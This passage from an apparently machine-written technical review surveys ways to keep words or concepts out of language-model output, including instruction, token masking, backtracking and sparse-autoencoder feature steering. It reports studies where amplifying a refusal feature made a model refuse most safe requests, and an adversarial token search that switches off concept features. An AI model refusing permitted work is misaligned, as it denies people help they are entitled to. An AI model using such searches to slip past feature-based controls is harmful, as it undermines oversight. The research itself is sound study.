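| | stem mask | 82.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
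| | backtracking | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | none | 34.0 | 45.9 | 17.5 | 4.1 |
| | instruction | 97.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| | stem mask | 92.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| | backtracking | 87.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 12.4 |

Both generation-time bans kept the forbidden words out of all of Gemma's descriptions. SAE steering left them, or related forms, in 43%, compared with 64% with no control. Asking the model to avoid the words worked far better than steering. Single features often miss cases of the word they represent, and here the averaging probably made things worse. Candussio and colleagues also report 56.7% compliance for SAE steering. This equals the share of descriptions without forbidden words or related forms, so it probably doesn't count the 1.0% that gave away the target as failures.

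The steering result may even overstate compliance. Of the steered descriptions that people later read, 45% switched into another language, most often English, French or Spanish. The compliance checker looked for Italian stems, so it could miss a forbidden word translated into English.

With reasoning off, gpt-oss-20b gave away the target in 17.5% of its descriptions under both generation-time bans, compared with 3.1% under the instruction. It also did so in 12.9% with no control, so the bans explain only part of the 17.5%. Still, once the neighbouring words were banned, the model often used the most revealing word, which the bans didn't cover.

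Reasoning helped the model follow the instruction and nearly eliminated forbidden words. Candussio and colleagues write that the remaining violations were all related forms of those words, but their table lists 1.0% exact violations, or about two descriptions.

Related forms are a bigger problem in languages with many word endings. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) trained an English–Czech translation model to avoid words listed after the source sentence. Only 9% of the banned words appeared in the translations exactly as listed, but the share rose to 34% when the researchers compared dictionary forms, which also counted words with different endings. The model also replaced "diskusi" (discussion) with the alternative spelling "diskuzi". In one sentence, an added quotation mark changed how the tokenizer split a banned word, and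 the model produced the word.

They then trained a model on stems, hoping it would learn to avoid every form of a banned word. The gap between the two measures shrank from 25 points to 17, but the total got worse, and 39% of banned words returned in some form. The stem mask and backtracking did much better in Italian because a program enforced the ban, so the model didn't have to learn it.

An instruction is most likely to fail when the forbidden word is the obvious thing to write. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave the model Qwen2.5-7B 2,500 prompts with one natural answer, such as "Spill the ___" for "beans", and told it not to use that answer. He first measured $P_0$, the probability that the model gives the word when nobody forbids it. The curve he fitted to 40,000 samples is

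$$P(\text{violation}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

which gives about 6% for $P_0 = 0.1$ and 39% for $P_0 = 0.9$. The observed rates were 5% when $P_0$ was below 0.2 and 44% when it was at least 0.8. Prompts with the same $P_0$ varied widely, so the curve is much better at predicting averages than single cases. In 27% of the prompts where the model failed, the instruction had actually raised the probability of the forbidden word.

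Gemma broke the rules much less often in Taboo, although its unrestricted descriptions usually contained a forbidden word. The longer answers may explain this. Someone who has to finish "Spill the ___" in one word has few alternatives to "beans", while a 30-word description of an umbrella can mention storms, sticks or staying dry. If so, an instruction to avoid certain words would work better for a subject the model can describe in several ways than for a name or a date.

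### Whether a guesser could recover the word

To find out whether the descriptions still conveyed the target, Candussio and colleagues first used the two models as judges. A judge read the description without seeing the card, and the researchers looked at the probabilities it gave to the next token. The measure pass@10 is the share of cards for which the target's first token was among the ten most likely. These are the results for Gemma's descriptions, in percent:

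| Control | Gemma as judge | gpt-oss-20b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24.7 | 9.3 |
| instruction | 11.3 | 3.6 |
| stem mask | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| backtracking | 17.0 | 8.8 |
| SAE steering | 21.1 | 5.7 |

All the rates are low, even with no ban. Both judges did better on descriptions written under the generation-time bans than on those written under the instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an instructed model becomes overcautious and writes vaguely, while a blocked one has to find a precise paraphrase. This is plausible, but with Gemma as judge the difference between backtracking and the instruction is 11 cards out of 194.

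With Gemma as judge, SAE steering looks best among the controls, but many of its descriptions still contained forbidden words, which make the target easy to guess. A fair comparison would use only the descriptions that complied. The descriptions that gpt-oss-20b wrote without reasoning have the same problem. Under backtracking, Gemma's pass@10 on these was 24.7%, but 17.5% of them contained the target itself.

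The judges were also poor guessers. With Gemma's descriptions, neither judge ever ranked the target's first token highest under any control. This may be partly because the most likely next token was often an article or formatting. The measure can also overstate accuracy, since a judge that gets the first token right might not finish the right word.

Eight people then guessed the target words from descriptions of 80 of the 194 cards, with each card appearing under two conditions. They guessed correctly in 38.1% of cases for the two generation-time bans combined, 31.0% for SAE steering and 23.4% for the instruction. These percentages match 24 correct guesses out of 63, 9 out of 29 and 15 out of 64. With so few guesses, the differences could be due to chance. For example, 9 correct guesses out of 29 are compatible with a true rate of about 17% to 49%. The groups also mix descriptions from different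 models, except for SAE steering, which Candussio and colleagues tried only on Gemma.

People did far better with descriptions that other people had written under the same rules, guessing 85% of the targets from carefully written clues and 95% from spontaneous ones. The spontaneous figure may be higher partly because clue-givers adjusted as they went. For the careful clues, pass@10 was 25.0% with Gemma as judge and 2.5% with gpt-oss-20b. So the low scores in the table partly reflect weak judges, but the models' descriptions were also worse than the human ones.

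The human clues are the strongest evidence that banning words leaves a concept expressible. Of the 40 careful clues, 39 avoided both the forbidden words and their related forms, and readers still recovered most of the targets. The evidence from the models is weaker. "Semolino" (semolina) was described as a bump on the skin under SAE steering and as a drop of liquid under a generation-time ban. Candussio and colleagues flagged 25 of 160 descriptions as inappropriate in this way. A small model may have learned little about semolina, and since nobody tried to guess the targets from Gemma's unrestricted descriptions, we can't tell how much of the loss the ban caused.

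However, guess rates probably understate how much useful content gets past a ban, because a chatbot user already knows the subject, while a Taboo guesser has to work it out. For example, gpt-oss-20b described "falegname" (carpenter) as "the art of transforming wood", which may be too vague for a guesser but still tell someone who asked about carpenters a good deal.

Translation researchers have relied on this kind of rewording for years. *ParaBank* (2019) describes a method for producing paraphrases on a large scale by banning particular words from a translation system's output, so that it uses others. In an example from Jon and colleagues, "He dodged the ball" becomes "He avoided the ball" when "dodge" is banned.

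Jon and colleagues also measured when this stops working. They penalised nearly every content word of a first Czech translation and scored the second translation with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. When 38% of the penalised words had disappeared, the score was 0.594, close to the original 0.599. When 70% had disappeared, it was 0.387. Some of the missing words will have reappeared with different endings, so the true amount of rewording was smaller. Even so, a sentence could evidently lose many of its words before its meaning suffered much.

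### Correct answers with the first choice blocked

*Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) scored answers to questions, which comes closer to what a chatbot user needs. Whenever the model is about to start a new word, a program masks the model's top-ranked token and lets it finish whatever word it starts instead. The prompt contains no mention of a ban. The researchers counted how many of the school maths problems that a model normally solves it could still solve with the masking.

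With instruction training, Gemma 3 12B kept 90% of its correct answers and Qwen2.5 32B kept 93%, while Llama 3.1 8B kept only 16%. When the program masked the eight most likely tokens at the start of each word, Gemma still kept 51% and Qwen 74%. Llama's failed answers often became incoherent and repeated a fragment until they ran out of space. Few failed because of simple arithmetic mistakes. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters kept about 75% on a slightly different measure, so size probably explains part of the difference. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, kept 6%.

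Larger models and models with instruction training generally handled the bans better. Without that training, Gemma 3 12B kept 25%. As with oddly split text, models that perform better in general are also less affected when they can't use their usual wording.

The test is less strict than a permanent ban in one respect, because a masked token becomes available again at the next step. It can also miss numerals, which matters in maths problems. But it interferes with almost every word, while a word list affects only a few. If a model can still give an answer under this test, it could probably still give that answer with the word "umbrella" banned.

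Under the same mask, every model scored zero or almost zero on a set of Python programming tasks. A Python program needs words such as "return" and "for" in certain places, and Python has no synonyms for them. Rewording works only where a language has more than one way to say something, so a word ban can be very effective against content with a fixed form. The model could still explain in prose what the program would do.

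The effect of a ban also depends on where in a word it applies. When Kamijo and colleagues masked tokens in the middle of words, Gemma's accuracy fell to 1%. In the same comparison, a stronger intervention at the starts of words left it at 81%. A model can usually choose another word if the ban applies at the start, but if it has already begun a word and cannot finish it, it produces broken text.

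### Banning thousands of phrases

The largest bans so far concern style. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) set out to remove expressions that language models overuse. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human text, and the combination "heart hammered ribs" about 1,200 times as often. The researchers built lists of up to 8,000 such patterns and compared several ways of suppressing them.

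Banning tokens worked worst. If the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on the first token also blocks all other words that start with that token. With 8,000 patterns on the list, Gemma's writing quality, as scored by another language model, fell from 68 to 28 out of 100, and the text became repetitive and misspelled.

A program can instead block only the last token of a banned sequence. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of "Alternatively", which a tokenizer might split into tokens 201, 305 and 412. The program blocks 412 only right after the model has produced 201 and 305. The model can still write other words that begin with those two tokens, but if it has started to write "Alternatively", it has to complete the fragment in some other way, which may produce an odd word.

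Paech and colleagues therefore used backtracking, much as in the Taboo study but for whole phrases. When a listed phrase appears, their program returns to its first token, lowers that token's probability and lets the model choose again. The new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \cdot 10^{-10s}$$

where $s$ runs from 0 (no ban) to 1 (a complete one). Intermediate values allow a word through when nothing else would fit. In their example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" is on the list, and $s = 0.2$. After "The art of", the word has a probability of 0.99, which the program cuts to 0.0099. The next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005, about 5% of that. The program discards any candidate below 10% of the leading one, so "tapestry" stays. A company that dislikes a word as a cliché would want this exception. One that wants to keep the subject out of its chatbot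 would have to set $s$ to 1, since the exception applies exactly when a user asks about it.

At full strength, the method removed all the listed patterns, and the quality score rose slightly. It can also suppress sentence patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y". The rewriting slowed the system to about a third of its normal speed with 1,000 patterns and about a twenty-fifth with 8,000. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, because few people would need such a long list.

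Training the ban into the model avoids the delay. At each point where a listed phrase would have begun, the training lowers the score of its first token and raises the scores of several alternatives. This removed 92% of the patterns from Gemma's output with a list of 2,000 and 83% with a list of 8,000, while the quality score stayed within about two points of the original. It removed 66% for Llama 3.3 70B, which training damaged more easily.

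All these percentages cover only the listed wording. In one training example, a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess", and the model learns to continue with "Madelyne" or "Nadia" instead of "Elara". That fully solves the problem for someone tired of reading about Elara, but it doesn't help an operator who wants no princesses, because the story still has one.

Banning the phrases a model overuses can also lead it to overuse others. Paech and colleagues' software analyses the model's writing, bans the overused phrases, and then analyses what the model writes under the ban. According to their notes on the settings, extra rounds catch overused phrases that emerge only after the first ones are banned.

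## Suppressing a concept through sparse autoencoder features

In the Taboo study, SAE steering used a single feature for each forbidden word, and only 55.7% of the descriptions followed the rules. A single feature often fails to fire on some expressions of its concept, and SAE training makes such failures more likely.

### Choosing a feature and clamping it

An SAE's features come without labels. People usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, or have a language model do so. If the top twenty texts for a feature all mention umbrellas, it will be labeled "umbrellas". But those twenty texts can't show whether there are other umbrella texts on which the feature did not fire. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) points out that most work on SAEs relies on such examples, and that the few earlier checks of recall gave worse results than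 expected.

A feature's label is also a poor guide to what happens when someone changes the feature. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) therefore used trials to choose a feature that would make Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model refuse more requests. They recorded one refusal of a dangerous request and found that fewer than 100 of the 24,576 features were active on at least two of its tokens. They then amplified candidates from this set on a sample of 250 questions and chose feature 22373, which raised the refusal rate most consistently.

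To clamp a feature is to fix its strength at a chosen value $c$, whatever the text. An SAE reconstructs an activation imperfectly, so O'Brien and colleagues added the missing remainder back afterwards. The net effect on the activation $\mathbf{x}$ is then

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - f_j(\mathbf{x}))\,\mathbf{w}_j$$

where $f_j(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's natural strength and $\mathbf{w}_j$ its decoder direction. A large $c$ amplifies the concept. With $c = 0$, a feature that fired at strength 4 loses all of it, and the activation changes by $-4\mathbf{w}_j$. If the feature was silent, $f_j(\mathbf{x})$ was already zero and nothing changes. Clamping to zero can therefore suppress a concept only in texts where the feature fires.

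Some operators instead clamp the feature to a negative value, but only when it fires. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses this method to remove knowledge of a subject. It has the same gap, since it doesn't affect texts where the feature doesn't fire. Adding a fixed negative multiple of the feature's direction at every step, as in the Taboo study, does affect those texts, but it also changes every text unrelated to the concept.

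### The "starts with S" feature that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues studied these gaps using first letters, because a word's first letter is beyond dispute. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked for the first letter of another word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one property in the model's activations. They then looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe.

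In one sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 looked like a "starts with S" feature. It fired on most of the S-words tested but not on "short". A narrower feature, 1085, fired on that word instead. It responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT".

The model still contained the information that "short" begins with S. When the researchers switched off feature 1085, the model's preference for the correct letter fell much more than when they switched off any other feature. After they removed only the part of feature 1085 that pointed along the probe's direction, switching off the rest made no significant difference. So this narrower feature was supplying the first-letter information in place of feature 6510. Its direction matched the probe only about a fifth as well as feature 6510's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount.

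Chanin and colleagues named this "feature absorption". Clamping feature 6510 to zero would remove the "starts with S" signal from most S-words but leave it intact for "short".

Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a general feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, one SAE had separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L". Splitting is a fairly minor problem for an operator, who can find and clamp both features. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still looks complete.

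### Why training rewards absorption

Training an SAE penalizes active features, and absorption lowers this penalty. Suppose every text with a narrow concept ("short") also has a general one ("starts with S"). Let $p_{11}$ be the share of texts that have both concepts and $p_{10}$ the share that have only the general one. If the SAE has one clean feature for each concept, both features fire at strength 1 on "short".

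The SAE can instead reduce the general feature's response by $\delta$ whenever the narrow concept is present, and add $\delta$ times the general direction to the narrow feature's own direction. The general feature then supplies $1-\delta$ of the general direction and the narrow feature supplies the remaining $\delta$, so the reconstruction stays exact. The average penalty, if it adds up the strengths of the features, is

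$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). For example, if the general concept appears in 25% of texts and the narrow one in 5%, then $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The penalty drops from 0.30 to 0.25 and the reconstruction costs nothing extra. Under the penalty given earlier, which counts active features regardless of strength, only full absorption saves anything.

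Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with an SAE trained on artificial activations built from four known concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they appeared independently. But when a narrow concept appeared only together with a more general one, at the frequencies above, the general concept's feature stopped firing whenever the narrow concept was present.

The saving, $\delta p_{11}$, grows with the frequency of the narrow concept. If real SAEs behave the same way, an umbrella feature is more likely to lose a common expression such as "parasol" than an obscure one, which is the opposite of what an operator would want.

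Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers varied the general concept's strength, the general feature often still fired, but at about 0.22 instead of 1. It stopped firing when the concept's strength fell to 0.75. A control that acts only when the feature fires above a certain strength could miss the weak cases too.

The consequence for coverage is easy to compute. Suppose ten expressions all refer to umbrellas, and the umbrella feature fires on seven of them. It misses "parasol", "brolly" and "cocktail umbrella", each of which has its own feature. Coverage is

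$$\frac{7}{10} = 0.7$$

if people use all ten equally often. If the three missing expressions make up half of the umbrella messages, coverage on real traffic is only 0.5.

A feature like this can still get a good score. Researchers often report F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the feature's firings that are correct) with recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

With no false alarms and a recall of 0.7, F1 is 0.82. Feature 6510 had an F1 of 0.81, which is compatible with missing three cases in ten, although its precision and recall may have differed from those in this example.

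### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues first proposed a cautious measure, which counted a word as a case of absorption only if the probe classified it correctly, none of the main features for its letter activated, and a single other feature clearly had the largest effect on the model's answer. It therefore missed partial absorption and cases where several features contributed to the effect. It also stopped working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to another position in the text.

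Even so, the researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had published. It was more common in SAEs with more features and in those that allowed fewer features to be active at once. No SAE's first-letter features matched the probes' F1 score.

SAEBench measures how much of the concept comes from the wrong features. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ its direction and $\mathbf{p}$ the probe's direction, then $a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}$ is the feature's contribution to the concept. The absorption score for a word is

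$$A = \frac{\sum_{i \in O} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}}{\sum_{i \in O} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p} + \sum_{i \in M} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}}$$

where $M$ is the set of main features for the letter, including any that result from splitting, and $O$ is the set of other features that contribute positively. The score is zero if the main features already account for the whole of the concept in the activation. The benchmark averages over all words that the probe gets right and reports one minus the average, so that higher is better.

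In a hypothetical set of ten words, the main features contribute nothing to "short" and another feature contributes 5, so $A = 1$. For "sun" and "salt", the main features contribute 4 and others contribute 1, so $A = 0.2$. If $A = 0$ for the other seven words, the average is 0.14 and the published figure is $1 - 0.14 = 0.86$. Coverage is the fraction of words on which the main features fire, which is 0.9 here because they fire on every word except "short". An operator who needs coverage has to measure it separately.

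Karvonen and colleagues set no minimum for how much the other features must contribute, so their score probably includes some small, incidental contributions. The original measure has the opposite fault and misses some real ones. Both measures also test only the first letters of words. The argument from the sparsity penalty applies equally to concepts such as pigs and mammals, or parasols and umbrellas, but the measured rates may not hold for them.

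The benchmark covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. In six of the designs, absorption got clearly worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. An operator who chooses a larger dictionary to get a more exact umbrella feature may therefore get one with more gaps. Allowing more features to be active reduced absorption.

### How features respond to changed wording

Feature sensitivity is how reliably a feature fires on texts similar to those used to label it. Absorption lowers sensitivity, and small changes in wording may too. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed a single token in a short text and compared which features were active before and after. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with 200 pairs of unrelated texts from each of four collections, such as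 business and sports headlines.

In the main experiment, an automated search went through each position in the text in turn and chose the new token that would disturb the SAE most, and the researchers averaged the results. In Gemma 2 9B, the changed text typically shared only 20% to 30% of its most active features with the original. When the search was set to imitate the features of an unrelated text, it nearly doubled the overlap with that text. When it targeted single features, it succeeded with over 60% of them, and with about 90% when the goal was to switch the feature off. It consistently failed to switch on the features with the weakest response, many of which probably never activate on any text.

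To see whether the model itself still understood the text, the researchers trained probes on its activations to detect one broad property of the texts in each collection, such as whether a headline was about business. Changing the tokens made the probes miss this property in at most 4.5% more of the texts, and in several cases made no difference. The model's summaries of the texts seldom mentioned the new token.

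Li and colleagues' evidence supports a somewhat weaker claim than their conclusion that the SAE is fragile and the model is not. They assume that changing one token barely changes the meaning, but one word can matter a lot, as in "she lost her umbrella" and "she lost her passport". A headline can still be about business after one word changes while its more specific subject is different, so some of the feature changes may have been correct. The search also targeted only the SAE, so it doesn't show that the probes would remain stable under a search aimed at them.

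A smaller test in the same study is more informative about ordinary rewording. The researchers had another language model replace one word of each text with a synonym, in 50 versions. The overlap with the original's active features fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and the SAE, but none of the five strongest features in any text switched off. This is encouraging for an operator who relies on a strongly active feature. However, the language model was free to replace any word, and the result might be less favourable if it had always replaced the word that the feature depended on.

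Karne found a similar overlap when he compared Serbian sentences. His paraphrases shared about 70% of their features, by the same estimate that gave 73% for a change of script. So in both studies, roughly three in ten active features changed when the meaning stayed much the same. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since a paraphrase changes much more than one word.

### What amplifying refusal cost

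Changing a feature that works may affect more than the intended concept. O'Brien and colleagues clamped their refusal feature to 10 or 12 and tested Phi-3 Mini on requests and standard exams. For comparison, they tried a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. All figures are percentages.

| | Unchanged | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
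| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
| Safe requests refused | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 | 67.2 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

At the higher setting the model refused nearly every unsafe request, but it also refused two thirds of the safe ones and lost more than half of its accuracy in maths. MMLU has four choices per question, so a score of 36% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The instruction was less effective against unsafe requests in this test, but it barely lowered the model's exam scores. In longer conversations that led up to a harmful request, the instruction worked slightly better on average than the stronger clamp.

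O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the exam answers, so the lost accuracy came from wrong answers. On MMLU, the model picked answer C far more often than any other. To check whether the damage was specific to the refusal feature, they also amplified a feature for Western philosophy. Exam scores fell by as much or more, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing one feature to a high value, whatever that feature represents.

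A repeat of the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. Refusals of unsafe requests rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, while accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1% on MMLU and from 78.9% to 60.7% in maths. The researchers also report that refusals of safe requests on a second test rose from 8% to 60.65%. This is the same as their unrounded figure for maths accuracy, so one of them may be a copying error.

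This damage comes from amplifying a feature, and suppressing one may do less. Clamping a feature to 12 moves the activation a long way at every token where the feature is normally inactive, while clamping it to zero leaves those tokens unchanged. Suppressing an umbrella feature should therefore do little harm to a maths answer, though O'Brien and colleagues did not test suppression. They suggest limiting the damage by steering only when a separate classifier flags a request as one that might be unsafe.

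In the later paper *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested whether side effects are predictable. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added the feature's direction once, at the last token of many different texts, then measured how consistent the effect on next-token scores was across texts and how many features in a later layer changed. Duan then tried to predict both measurements from statistics that need no steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of its neighbours.

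The predictions were good enough to be useful, but their accuracy varied by model. In GPT-2 small, the features predicted to steer cleanly were more consistent and disturbed fewer other features. In Pythia-70M they were more consistent, in Llama 3.1 8B they disturbed fewer other features, and in Gemma 2 2B they showed only a partial improvement in how much they disturbed other features. The most useful statistic also differed between models, so an operator could screen candidate features this way but would have to redo the work for each model. The screening also doesn't measure coverage, so a feature that steers cleanly may still miss "parasol".

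### Groups of features, hierarchies and labelled examples

An operator can try to counter absorption by clamping several features together. If "parasol", "brolly" and "cocktail umbrella" have their own features, clamping those along with the general one raises coverage in the earlier example from 0.7 to 1. But the operator first has to find these features, and each one added can bring new false alarms, as with a word list. The feature for cocktail umbrellas, for example, may also carry information about cocktails.

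SAEBench tests groups of features by setting them to zero. In one test, a classifier meant to recognise professions has also learned to rely on gender. SAEBench removes the features most related to gender, in groups of 5 to 500, to see whether the classifier improves. Removal is a stricter test than steering because a concept disappears completely only if the group includes every feature that carries it. Steering a few of those features strongly can change the model's behaviour even if the group misses others.

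For most designs, groups of a given size did worse on this test as the dictionary grew, and using larger groups did not remove the disadvantage. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting and absorption spread each concept over more features. If so, an operator with a large dictionary needs a larger group to cover a concept as fully.

Hierarchical SAEs are meant to prevent the problem during training. The Matryoshka SAE learns broad and fine features at the same time. It had the best absorption scores in the benchmark, and they got only slightly worse with a larger dictionary. Its results on the gender test generally improved with dictionary size. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, its advantage on that test disappeared, possibly because the model represents such concepts less clearly.

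*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the network. Each broad feature has its own small SAE for narrower cases, which runs only when the broad feature is active. The "corgi" feature can't fire unless the "dog" feature does, so it can't take over from it. A different broad feature could still take over. If the SAE places "parasol" under a beach feature, the umbrella feature may still fail to fire. The design reconstructed Gemma 2 2B's activations better than a standard SAE, but that doesn't show that absorption has gone.

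One of its broad features fires on "nuptials" and "betrothed", on the Hindi word "shaadi" and on the Serbian word "svadba", so it covers synonyms and translations that an English word list would miss. The SAE learned from Wikipedia articles in several languages, which probably helped. But Muchane and colleagues show only some of the strongest examples, so the expressions that the feature misses are unknown. The examples for its narrower features include a proposed tie-up involving the software company Oracle, which a control on marriage would stop by mistake.

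An operator who already knows the concept can compute a direction from labelled examples instead of using an SAE. The first-letter probes were made this way, and they beat all the SAE features. In one SAEBench test, the researchers try to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing its language. A supervised method scored 0.87, which they use as the upper reference for SAEs. But someone must collect the examples, and the direction may not cover expressions unlike any of them.

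### Finding the same feature again

Even a well-tested feature may have no counterpart in another SAE. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations from 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched a reference feature after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the model's activations almost as well as the reference.

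The amount of data is probably not the only reason for the mismatch. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features. But other work they cite found that the features that fail to reappear carry little of the information, and that the directions a whole dictionary spans stay similar.

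This favours suppressing groups of features over single features. In a test of whether removing a group affects only the intended class, the SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues scored about the same regardless of the amount of data. An operator could therefore expect to find a group that works in a new SAE, but would have to choose its features again. Suppressing a whole subject was less dependable, as results varied widely between SAE designs and amounts of data.

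More data did not systematically reduce absorption either, and the smaller SAEs often did better than the reference. The earlier calculation would predict this, since the reward for absorption comes from the penalty on active features and does not change with longer training.

A change to the language model can cause similar trouble. Companies often prune a model, deleting some of its weights to make it cheaper to run, and might keep using an SAE trained before the pruning. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, studied this in four models. They found that deleting the smallest weights harmed the SAE more than methods that consider how the model uses each weight did. The damage was greatest in the middle layers, where Karvonen's team and Duan placed several of their SAEs.

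Gupte and colleagues also warn that overall scores can hide the damage. Even with a reconstruction score of 0.99, 5% of the features can behave wrongly, and the umbrella feature could be one of them. After any retraining or pruning, the operator would need to run the list of umbrella expressions through the model again and count how many still activate the feature.

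## Whether a steering direction carries a meaning or a label

A direction computed from labelled umbrella texts may also capture something else that sets them apart, such as talk of rain. If steering makes the model write less about umbrellas, the operator still has to find out whether the direction acts on the idea, on one word for it, or on some quirk of the test.

Two research groups studied whether a steering direction carries a meaning or a label in 2026. Each applied the same change to a model while varying the questions or the answer options. Their results seem to conflict at first. One group changed the direction for a single word, and this altered the answers to quite different questions. The other built directions for a meaning, but these mostly raised the score of a particular answer letter.

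### One direction for every token

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which reads off the words a model is ready to use at a given point, including words it never writes. It does this by giving every token in the vocabulary its own direction at every layer.

A Jacobian is a table of small effects. Here each entry gives how much one number in the final vector changes when one number at an earlier layer changes slightly. These effects vary from text to text, so the researchers averaged them over 1,000 prompts:

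$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The vector $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and positions. Because the average includes later positions, the lens also picks up words the model might write later.

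The model multiplies its final vector by a matrix, $W_U$, to get logits. Each row of the product $W_U J_\ell$ is one token's direction at layer $\ell$. On average across contexts, a small change along the row for "umbrella" raises that token's logit more than an equally small change in any other direction.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, the row for "umbrella" in $W_U$ is (1, 0), and

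$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The direction for "umbrella" at layer $\ell$ is then (1, 2), so the second number affects the word's score twice as much as the first. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and would use (1, 0), which ignores the second number. The two methods agree in the last few layers, where little processing remains, but differ in earlier layers.

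To read an activation, the researchers apply the whole matrix to it and rank the vocabulary by the resulting scores:

$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell \mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before it computes logits, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face's website, gives an example in which Google's small Gemma 3 4B was given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The word "spiders" ranked first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, although it isn't in the prompt. At layer 25 the top words shifted to body parts such as "legs" and "claws". A control that watched the direction for "spiders" might therefore catch a description that a word list misses.

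### Exchanging two words inside the model

A word that ranks highly might merely accompany the model's reasoning without affecting it. The Anthropic researchers therefore exchanged the strengths of two words' directions and left the rest of the activation $\mathbf{h}$ alone:

$$\mathbf{c} = V^{\dagger}\mathbf{h}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + V(\sigma(\mathbf{c}) - \mathbf{c})$$

The columns of $V$ are the two directions, $\mathbf{c}$ holds their strengths, and $\sigma$ swaps these strengths. The pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ gives the strengths even when the directions overlap. If "umbrella" has the direction (1, 0, 0) and "passport" has (0, 1, 0), an activation of (3, 0.5, 2) becomes (0.5, 3, 2).

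When a prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. After the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. They repeated this with 50 prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, each time using a random replacement from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the most likely in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

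These results could also arise if the direction for "spider" contained a little of "8", because exchanging the animals would then also exchange the answers. To check, the researchers exchanged the answers directly and compared the layers at which each exchange took effect. Exchanging the intermediate words took effect about 17% earlier, so the model apparently used the animal before it had computed the number.

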